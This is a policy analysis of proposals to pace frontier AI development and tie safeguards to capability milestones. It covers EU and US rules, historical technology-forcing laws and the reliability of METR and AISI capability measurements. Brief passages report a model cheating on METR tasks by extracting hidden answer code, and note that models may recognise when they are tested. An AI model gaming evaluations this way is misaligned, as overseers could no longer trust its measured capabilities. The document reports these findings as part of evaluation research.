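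At the fitted productivity, a year of full-time safety research would achieve about four of the 5.8 halvings, leaving the 18 months of development for the rest. The theoretical minimum productivity is about 0.57 of the fitted value, and the plan needs at most 21 percent more than that minimum, or about 0.69 of the fitted value. Gan does not establish whether both promises can hold between 0.57 and 0.69.

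The plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe at the lowest productivity for which it works, against 75 percent at full speed. If the developer gives all its spare compute to safety research, customers lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, but only 13 percent of the value over five years. The five-year percentage is small because compute is about 1,000 times its starting level by then, so most of the value comes near the end.

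If the regulator has good evidence that productivity is at the fitted value, the developer can do much better. The version of the plan that loses customers the least value then needs only 7.5 months of learning and reduces their five-year value by 4.1 percent. Measuring how much safety research reduces risk would therefore be worth a lot of money, even to people who care mainly about using AI.

Compute floors fix the dates at which capabilities arrive, so the risk depends on how productive safety research is, whereas a ceiling fixes the risk and allows delays. If safety research turned out to be half as productive as expected, a developer under floors would reach each milestone on schedule but with more risk, while a developer under a ceiling would reach the milestones late.

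Fixed floors also become less restrictive as compute grows. In Gan's model, cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of compute makes it about three times slower at first. After 20 months, total compute has grown tenfold, so 5 percent of it equals the original 50 percent. The AI Futures Project makes the related criticism that constant floors gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. It would rather have that time late in the period, when the danger is greater and better AI could help with safety research.

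### How far to trust the numbers

The calculations depend on the judgments of one group, the AI Futures Project, which supplied the 75 percent risk, the 18 months of development and the year that a rival needs to catch up. The group says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop and how hard alignment is. Fitting a model to these figures shows what they imply, but doesn't make them more likely to be right. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked the output.

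The most important unknown is the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in terms of risk. If it were half the fitted value, the 5.8 halvings would take about 34 months even if all compute went to safety research. At a quarter, they would take almost six years. The regulator would have to break one of its promises, and might not find out until the pause was under way. Amodei believes, and may well be right, that safety researchers can learn much more from today's models than from those of 2023, but a regulator couldn't tell from this whether a year is enough.

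Learning first also requires that lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones. Gan finds that the gap between the minimum productivity and the level at which the plan is sure to work is wider if knowledge loses value as capability grows, or if early research is less productive. Delaying the research would help in both cases, but it would leave earlier models less protected, and a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling. The AI Futures Project prefers time late in the period, which suggests that it doubts how much researchers can learn early on.

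A commercial developer would also struggle to carry out the plan. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months even if the company sells nothing for two years. Investors or a government would have to pay for the new chips, and that extra compute lets the company catch up while using a smaller share of it for research. A plan that reserved most compute for customers would be easier to finance but leave less for learning.

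The paper is still useful for comparing proposals. A 60-day wait that delays superintelligence by four months uses about a third of the 12 months that Gan allows. Whether those four months reduce the danger depends on what safety researchers do with them, and a waiting period doesn't require anyone to do more safety research.

### Objections to pacing

The usual objection to such limits is that rivals would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, and argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he thinks the US has time for reasonable precautions while it restricts China's access to chips. thezvi believes the lead is larger than Amodei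 suggests. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant countries, because the answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition is about China.

These replies are convincing for a delay of a few months but weaker for a delay of a year, which would use up all the time the AI Futures Project thinks the US has. Gan treats the rival's catch-up time as fixed, but a rival could shorten it by stealing a model or spending more. The AI Futures Project would tighten the American risk limit if China adopted similar rules, and relax it if China accelerated. The limit would then depend partly on how strict a limit a government can accept while competing with China, and less on how dangerous the models are.

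A law can bind every frontier developer in a country at once, which matters to companies that fear losing customers if they alone are careful. OpenAI has asked for common standards for this reason. Amodei wants the 60 to 90 days to apply to all frontier developers, while Anthropic is trying only 14. However, Tech Trenches argues that a rich company could bear the extra costs much more easily than a smaller one trying to reach the frontier.

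Companies might also misclassify capability compute as safety compute. Much research improves both safety and capability, and a regulator knows far less about it than the company does. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish their safety research, so that a company that disguised capability research as safety research would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. But a company that had to publish everything might keep its best models and methods out of its safety research, which would make the results less useful. For this reason, the AI Futures Project would start with a floor of only 5 percent, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the floor if the work improved safety without adding much to capability. Even then, it assumes in its modelling that the safety compute helps capability as much as another 5 percent of compute for capability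 research would.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is harder to check. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research, and that Amodei's essay includes no provision for logging which tasks used the new model or for publishing that log. Outsiders also can't easily verify the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run, because they never saw the original schedule. A rule with a clear log would be better evidence of pacing than an announcement.

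Risk estimates are even more open to dispute than compute estimates. Two competent assessors could differ tenfold on the same company's monthly risk, with no accident record to check their estimates against. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project itself, think that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. According to Common Dreams, they fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". thezvi similarly worries that a company could easily write a mandatory risk report that satisfies the rule without revealing much.

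The AI Futures Project concedes much of this in its proposal. It expects companies to press assessors to play down the danger, and warns that a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish companies it dislikes. Averaging several assessors' estimates, with the same weights for every company, would help, but the assessors could all overlook the same thing. A government that doesn't trust its assessors could keep the compute floors or the lag, which are cruder but easier to verify. This is a good reason to begin with those rules, even for someone who considers the risk cap better in principle.

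The remaining objection is that delay would harm people. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Pacing would postpone some of those cures, although most of the proposals would let people keep using existing models.

A rough way to weigh this is to measure a catastrophe in years of lost benefits, V. If a delay of d years reduces the chance of catastrophe by Δp, it is worthwhile when

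Δp × V > d.

In Gan's scenario, a one-year delay lowers the risk by 67 percentage points, so the delay is worthwhile if a catastrophe would destroy more than a year and a half of benefits. For someone who thinks the risk is only 1 percent, and that a year's delay would reduce it to 0.1 percent, the threshold is about 111 years of benefits. They might still accept the delay if they count the lives of future generations, but not if they count only the people alive today.

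## What laws and codes require

These limits are still proposals. Most rules that governments have adopted require developers to assess risks, publish their methods and report what goes wrong. The European Union comes closest to a capability-tied milestone, because it also asks developers to estimate when their models will reach a higher level of risk. Some older environmental laws went further and set deadlines for technology that manufacturers said they did not have.

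### Risk tiers in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from those capabilities. The Act states this duty briefly, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer can meet it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show the Commission's AI Office that they comply in some other way. An EU policy newsletter, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), counts 29 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

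Each signatory to the safety chapter writes a framework with risk tiers. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and the signatory's model must not yet have reached at least one of them. A developer whose model reaches the top tier therefore has to add another tier. The framework must also outline the safeguards that each tier would require.

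The Code lets developers define the tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes a possible tier for cybersecurity. A model reaches this tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must be ready to check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough.

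Signatories must also leave a safety margin for improvements after a test, abilities that the test missed, and safeguards that people bypass. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding. A forecast can therefore trigger this rule, unlike an ordinary if-then commitment, which takes effect when a test result comes in.

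### The duty to forecast

For each risk with tiers, the framework must include "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier any of their models has reached. An estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Signatories can use surveys, combined forecasts or estimates made with other developers, but must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

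Suppose a developer's best model has a time horizon of one hour on hacking challenges, and the next tier is METR's eight hours. The model is three doublings away, which would take a year if each doubling took four months. If the developer thought the doubling time could be anywhere from 89 to 207 days, its estimate would range from about 9 to 20 months. It could then conclude that the stronger security should be ready within nine months.

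The Code requires signatories to name the safeguards for a tier and estimate when they will reach that tier, but not to give a lead time or a date for starting work on the safeguards. In the report on each model, they must describe how they plan to develop it over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ, and what new safeguards they intend to add. A six-month plan is too short to cover a safeguard that takes a year to build. Even so, the Code has all four elements of a capability-tied milestone, including a rule against proceeding without the safeguard.

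A signatory could comply by giving a range too wide to be useful for planning, such as 2027 to 2035. It also has a reason to choose late dates, since an early one suggests that its risks will soon be unacceptable. The AI Office can challenge such estimates by comparing them with other developers' estimates and with what later happens. But Samwald and colleagues accept that information about future developments is subject to change, so it would be hard to punish a developer merely for a bad forecast.

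Estimates also go out of date. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in seven months, so a developer that relied on the annual review could have missed the change while it was happening. The Code also calls for signatories to collect relevant evidence after release to help keep estimates current. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July the AI Office discussed with signatories how data on real-world use could complement pre-release tests.

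### What signatories have published

The AI Office receives the unredacted frameworks, but signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps assess or reduce the risks. So outsiders can't tell how many estimates exist or how good they are.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, does not estimate when Google's models will reach the next capability level. Google may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress speeds up, which requires some forecasting, but only as far as the next full assessment. Google may have given the AI Office a longer forecast privately.

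The framework is more specific about safeguards than about dates. If a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost, Google recommends RAND Security Level 4 and stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it. Google can also accept weaker security if it at least matches what other companies apply to similar models, so a competitor's poor security could lower Google's own standard.

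The dates that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for automated research come from a voluntary roadmap and a product goal, not a legal duty. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements.

### Compute thresholds and the Commission's powers

Lawmakers mostly use training compute to decide which models to cover. The AI Act's test for systemic risk is capability, but it presumes that a model is capable enough if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The developer can then argue that the model is not that capable despite its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it then has to argue that the model is capable enough.

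California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would use about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

It would come under the European rule but not the American ones.

A fixed threshold covers more models as compute gets cheaper. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 developers, and warn that the threshold may soon cover hundreds of models. Many of those would be well behind the frontier. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law. In California, a state department will review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

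European duties for new models began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion, which is enough to matter when the company decides whether to delay a model.

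### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's similar RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to SB 53, takes effect a year later. In both states, the main duties apply to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | What triggers the main duties | What developers must do | Deadlines |
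|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that a model will |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report incidents | Publish the model report by release; report most incidents within 15 days |
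| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Report incidents within 72 hours |

These deadlines depend on when a training run, release or incident happens, not on a forecast of what models will be able to do. If a developer's models advanced two capability levels in a month, its deadlines for reporting an incident would stay the same. Legislators set the dates the laws took effect by the legislative calendar, not by any estimate of when safeguards would be needed.

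As quoted by METR, California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the developer's approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also cover how the developer applies safeguards based on those assessments. The law makes these if-then commitments enforceable but lets developers set the thresholds and choose the safeguards. It doesn't require the thresholds to be measurable or require developers to predict when a model will reach the next one.

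This is a large gap if the frameworks are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against practices in other high-risk industries, and the median was 18 percent. Even a framework that matched the best developer on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argues that the law prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments when models improve or competition grows. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law is better at exposing broken commitments than at penalizing them, because California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model.

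SB 53 does more to reveal risks that arise before release. Large developers must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous research model that the public has never seen, but officials still wouldn't learn from them when the next such model is due.

### Voluntary federal arrangements

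In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had finalised the testing framework by early August but kept it confidential. Companies don't have to take part, and neither they nor the government has to publish the results. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process productive.

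Thirty days can be enough for government testers to find a flaw that the developer can patch, but it isn't enough for the developer to build a safeguard that takes a year. The order also ties access to release, so it wouldn't cover a model that a company used only for its own research. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would have any consequence.

The White House added an accord in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. These measures could help a company keep its promises, but the accord is voluntary.

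Bills in Congress would go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one in September 2025 that would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme before releasing an advanced model. Like the state laws, it would use compute to decide which models are covered. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal puts more weight on capability. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four dangers the proposal covers: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own development. Developers would have to test for these and publish summaries, and the government could block a deployment. Anthropic wants Congress to override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the proposal's strongest measures.

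### Deadlines for cleaner cars

A government can also set a deadline for a safeguard before engineers know how to meet it. Economists call this technology forcing, and the US Clean Air Act of 1970 is a well-known example. The act required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models by the 1975 model year, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models a year later. Manufacturers protested that they had no technology to do this in mass production.

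Congress allowed for the possibility that they were right by letting a manufacturer ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for one extra year. The manufacturer had to show that it had made every good-faith effort and that the technology was not available. The National Academy of Sciences studied feasibility separately, so the agency did not have to rely only on the companies' word.

The EPA refused the first requests for an extension in 1972. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent the decision back because the agency had not adequately justified its prediction that the technology would be ready. The judges also thought that wrongly refusing an extension would be worse than wrongly granting one, because a refusal could shut down much of the car industry, while an extension would mean another year of dirtier cars.

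The agency then granted the extra year but set interim limits for 1975. The national limits required cuts of roughly 63 percent in hydrocarbons and 56 percent in carbon monoxide from the 1970 baseline. California's were stricter, requiring cuts of about three-quarters, so that manufacturers would have to introduce catalytic converters there first. A converter passes exhaust over a metal catalyst that turns much of the pollution into less harmful gases. Most new American cars had one in the 1975 model year, the original deadline.

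The full limits took much longer because Congress and the EPA granted further extensions during the energy crisis and amid concern that converters produced sulphuric acid.

| Pollutant | Limit equal to a 90 percent cut | Original model year | When the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams per mile | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams per mile | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams per mile | 1976 | Phased in from 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

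Every limit in the law took effect at least five years late. But the law still put catalytic converters on most new cars within five years, in large part because of the interim limits. If the EPA had postponed the whole deadline without setting interim limits, manufacturers could have waited to install them.

A company could not legally sell a new car that did not meet the standard, and it could be fined up to $10,000 for each one it sold. For a million cars, that would have been $10 billion. The government was reluctant to impose such a large penalty, which is partly why companies got their extensions.

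Converters also depended on a change outside the car. Lead in petrol ruins the catalyst, so the EPA required large filling stations to offer unleaded fuel from July 1974. Similarly, an AI developer may need different chips or data centres to reach the highest level of security, and a deadline that applies only to the developer will not get them built.

### A schedule that moved forward

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how a schedule can become stricter as evidence improves. It aimed to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Developed countries first agreed to halve CFC production and use from 1986 levels by mid-1998. In 1990 they agreed to end both by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the end date forward to 1996, whereas most of the car deadlines were postponed.

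The treaty requires governments to reassess its controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. The panels include engineers from industry, who can identify which uses have substitutes. Governments can then tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already controls, by consensus or, failing that, by a qualified majority. The change binds every party without further ratification.

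Developing countries could not move as quickly, so they had until 2010 to phase out CFCs and received money to help pay for the change. The protocol also let parties exempt essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, until substitutes were ready. It limited trade with countries outside the treaty, which reduced the advantage of refusing to join.

### Whether this would work for AI

Regulators could measure a car's emissions in grams per mile on a standard driving test and count tonnes of CFCs. Some AI safeguards are nearly as easy to specify. A law could require that by a certain date no single employee can copy a frontier model's weights, and inspectors could hire a team to attempt it. Engineers broadly know how to build such controls, much as they knew before 1970 that a catalyst could clean exhaust. A deadline would push companies to do the work at scale.

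Alignment is a much worse candidate. If a law required models to be 90 percent less likely to deceive their developers, nobody has a test that could establish whether a highly capable model complied, because the model may recognise when it is being tested. Under a strict deadline, companies would probably optimise for whatever test the regulator chose. It would be more sensible to require them to spend more on alignment research, or to stop at a capability threshold unless they have good evidence of safety.

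Cars and CFCs were already causing harm, so even a late safeguard helped. But an AI safeguard may be needed before a particular model exists, and a fixed date can't ensure that. The law could require the safeguard by, say, January 2028 or before a model reaches the relevant tier, whichever comes first. The forecasts in the EU Code would help the regulator choose the date, and the tier requirement would protect the public if the forecasts were wrong.

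Extensions are more dangerous for the same reason. The judges in 1973 could accept a year of dirtier cars because the extra damage was limited, but a year without adequate weight security could allow a theft that nobody can reverse. An AI law could still let a company ask for more time, but the company should have to keep its models below the tier while it waits. It could keep selling its existing models, so the regulator would not have to choose, as the EPA did, between giving in and closing an industry.

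The small number of frontier developers makes inspection easier. However, the United States could keep non-compliant cars off its roads wherever they were made, and AI rules are harder to enforce because anyone can copy a model whose weights are public. The EU can forbid a developer to sell a model in Europe, but this gives Europeans little protection from someone elsewhere who attacks them with a downloaded copy. National deadlines would therefore work best for safeguards at the leading companies, before dangerous weights spread.

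A review every four years would be far too slow. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 4,096-fold between reviews, and eightfold even with the EU Code's annual reassessment. Montreal's method would transfer better than its timetable. Technical panels could meet every few months, and a regulator could bring deadlines forward without waiting for the legislature.

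## How well AI capabilities can be measured and dated

A panel that moves an AI deadline has to know what models can do now and how quickly they are improving. Planners usually take both from METR's time horizon, so any error in that measurement affects their dates.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. To measure how long a task takes a person, METR usually pays skilled professionals to complete it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

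According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail and fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve gives

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The number β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is shorter than h.

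For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, METR estimated time horizons of about 12 hours at 50 percent success and 70 minutes at 80 percent, which implies a β of about 0.6. On this curve, the model would succeed at 82 percent of one-hour tasks and 30 percent of 48-hour tasks. But METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the 48-hour figure comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

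A time horizon is an average over tasks that differ a lot. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on how long people new to the problem take, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An experienced employee might need much less time.

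Time horizons differ even more between fields. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reports that they are similar in software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. A planner who worries about biological weapons therefore can't simply take a date from the software trend.

### Where the measurement breaks down

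METR has few tasks that are hard enough for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. It estimated the length of the rest. When METR (2026) compared estimates with measured times, 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are this noisy, the longest ones are probably too high, which makes the best models look better than they are.

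The curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its performance improves. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks of a few minutes that should be trivial for it. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, which then reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR tried several other reasonable ways to analyse the same model.

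| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks, with the correction | 5.3 hours |

The gap between 12 hours and 5.3 hours is 1.2 doublings, or almost five months of progress if time horizons double every four months. METR doesn't think the lower figures are right and regards the correction for task lengths as very uncertain. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger problem than the choice of analysis, because a different set of 228 tasks could easily double or halve a result.

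Cheating by models is a more serious difficulty. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from that summer, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

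At a four-month doubling time, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 18 months of progress. Either score is defensible. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but breaking into a test takes skill, and a model that can do it may be dangerous for that reason. METR used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That was sensible, but because the conclusion partly relies on the trend, a planner can't use Sol to check whether the trend has changed.

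The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has hit the same ceiling in cybersecurity. The longest task in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all six on every attempt. AISI can still calculate time horizons only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to fit a curve. Attackers don't have to keep to this limit, and AISI found that models' performance on its larger simulated attacks kept improving with more tokens, up to at least 100 million.

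A measurement also applies to only one version of a model. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A developer that tests only when it releases a new model could miss such an improvement.

### Deciding when nobody can tell

Ideally, a capability threshold avoids these problems because evaluators only have to decide whether a model has passed it. Anthropic expected this when it wrote its first policy in 2023, but by 2026 it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than anticipated. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it.

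Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can't argue strongly that the risk of them helping someone make a biological weapon is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, since making a weapon takes much more than answering questions. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

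Anthropic adds the safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra. The more uncertain the measurement is, the earlier this makes a developer act. With cheating counted as failure, METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Sol ran from 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold range, or three doublings. Suppose a rule applies at 40 hours. A developer that acts when the top of the interval reaches 40 hours would act on Sol. If it waited for the bottom to reach 40 hours, it would act three doublings later, which is a year at a four-month doubling time.

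Acting early in this way gives engineers some of the lead time they need, but the amount is accidental because it grows as the tests get less precise. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, covered only a fourfold range, or about two doublings. Better tests would remove part of the margin, so a developer that needs a year of lead time should set its trigger a year early on purpose.

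A finding that a developer "cannot rule out" a capability is also less useful for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that when it reached a threshold, it could use the evidence to convince governments and other companies to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made the case weak.

### Why doubling times differ

A planner can tolerate errors in single measurements if the trend is reliable, because time-horizon estimates that are always double the true value still grow at the right rate. METR has more confidence in its trend than in its estimate for any one model. However, published doubling times range from about three to eight months.

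| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original task set | Software and research | 50 percent | Since 2024 | 109 days |
| METR, enlarged task set | Software and research | 50 percent | Since 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, enlarged task set | Software and research | 50 percent | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, enlarged task set | Software and research | 50 percent | Since 2024 | 89 days |
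| AISI, November 2025 | Cybersecurity | 50 and 80 percent | Up to November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | 80 percent | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software and research | 80 percent | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

The estimated doubling time depends most on the period chosen. With the enlarged task set, it falls from 196 days to 89 when the starting year moves from 2019 to 2024. A shorter period is better if progress sped up in 2024, but it contains fewer models, so each one has more influence on the estimate. When AISI left out each model in turn from its February estimate, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months.

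Changing the tasks also changed the trend, even though the models were the same. On METR's enlarged task set, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35 and 57 percent lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55 percent higher. These changes made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

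The choice of success rate should matter less. If β stays the same from model to model, the 80 percent time horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50 percent one, so both double at the same rate, and METR finds that their trends are very similar. AISI's estimate of the doubling time from METR's data is longer than METR's own 89 days, partly because AISI starts later in 2024. METR also corrected an error in March, which lowered the 50 percent time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. That is about a third of a doubling, so the correction probably accounts for only a few days of the difference.

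Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a doubling time of roughly four months, a reasonable central figure for late 2026. But AISI's estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7 in one quarter, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

### A steadier index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can compare models that have no tests in common, as long as other models' results link those tests. Its points have no natural unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

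The best score has risen in almost a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of model. Thirteen models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and none was more than about 2.2 points off the line, or eight weeks of progress. This linear trend is consistent with the exponential growth in time horizons, which is also roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

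GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 on the index, slightly below the 162.5 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached a month earlier. This supports METR's view that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, and it makes a 270-hour time horizon for Sol hard to believe.

The steadiness comes partly from averaging, since a jump on one test has little effect on a score that combines many. But a planner who correctly predicts that the best model will score 170 at the end of the year still won't know whether it can break into a well-defended network.

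The recent rate of progress is also not certain to continue. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, using earlier data to predict later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. On all three, the best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several curves that keep getting steeper fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

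The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that sped up consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models intensively. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check.

### The record of forecasts

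Forecasts of measured capability have a short record, with errors in both directions. In its original paper, from March 2025, METR extended its trend of doubling every seven months and predicted that models would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. That now looks too late. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, models would reach 167 hours in spring 2028 even at the old rate. If the true figure for February was 5.3 hours, the lowest in METR's reanalysis, the date would be early 2029 at the latest. AISI's estimated doubling time of eight months was also too long.

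METR's trend has time horizons doubling every 89 days. Extending it from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 gives a forecast of about 31 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. That is almost three times METR's standard result for Sol but less than half of the 71 hours METR found after discarding attempts in which the model cheated, so it is unclear whether the forecast was too high or too low.

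METR's tasks can't be used to test two other forecasts either, because its measurements become unreliable at 16 hours, or two working days. In early 2026, a post called *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when developers could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning. Anthropic wrote in June that tasks of several days could come within reach before the end of the year if the trend held.

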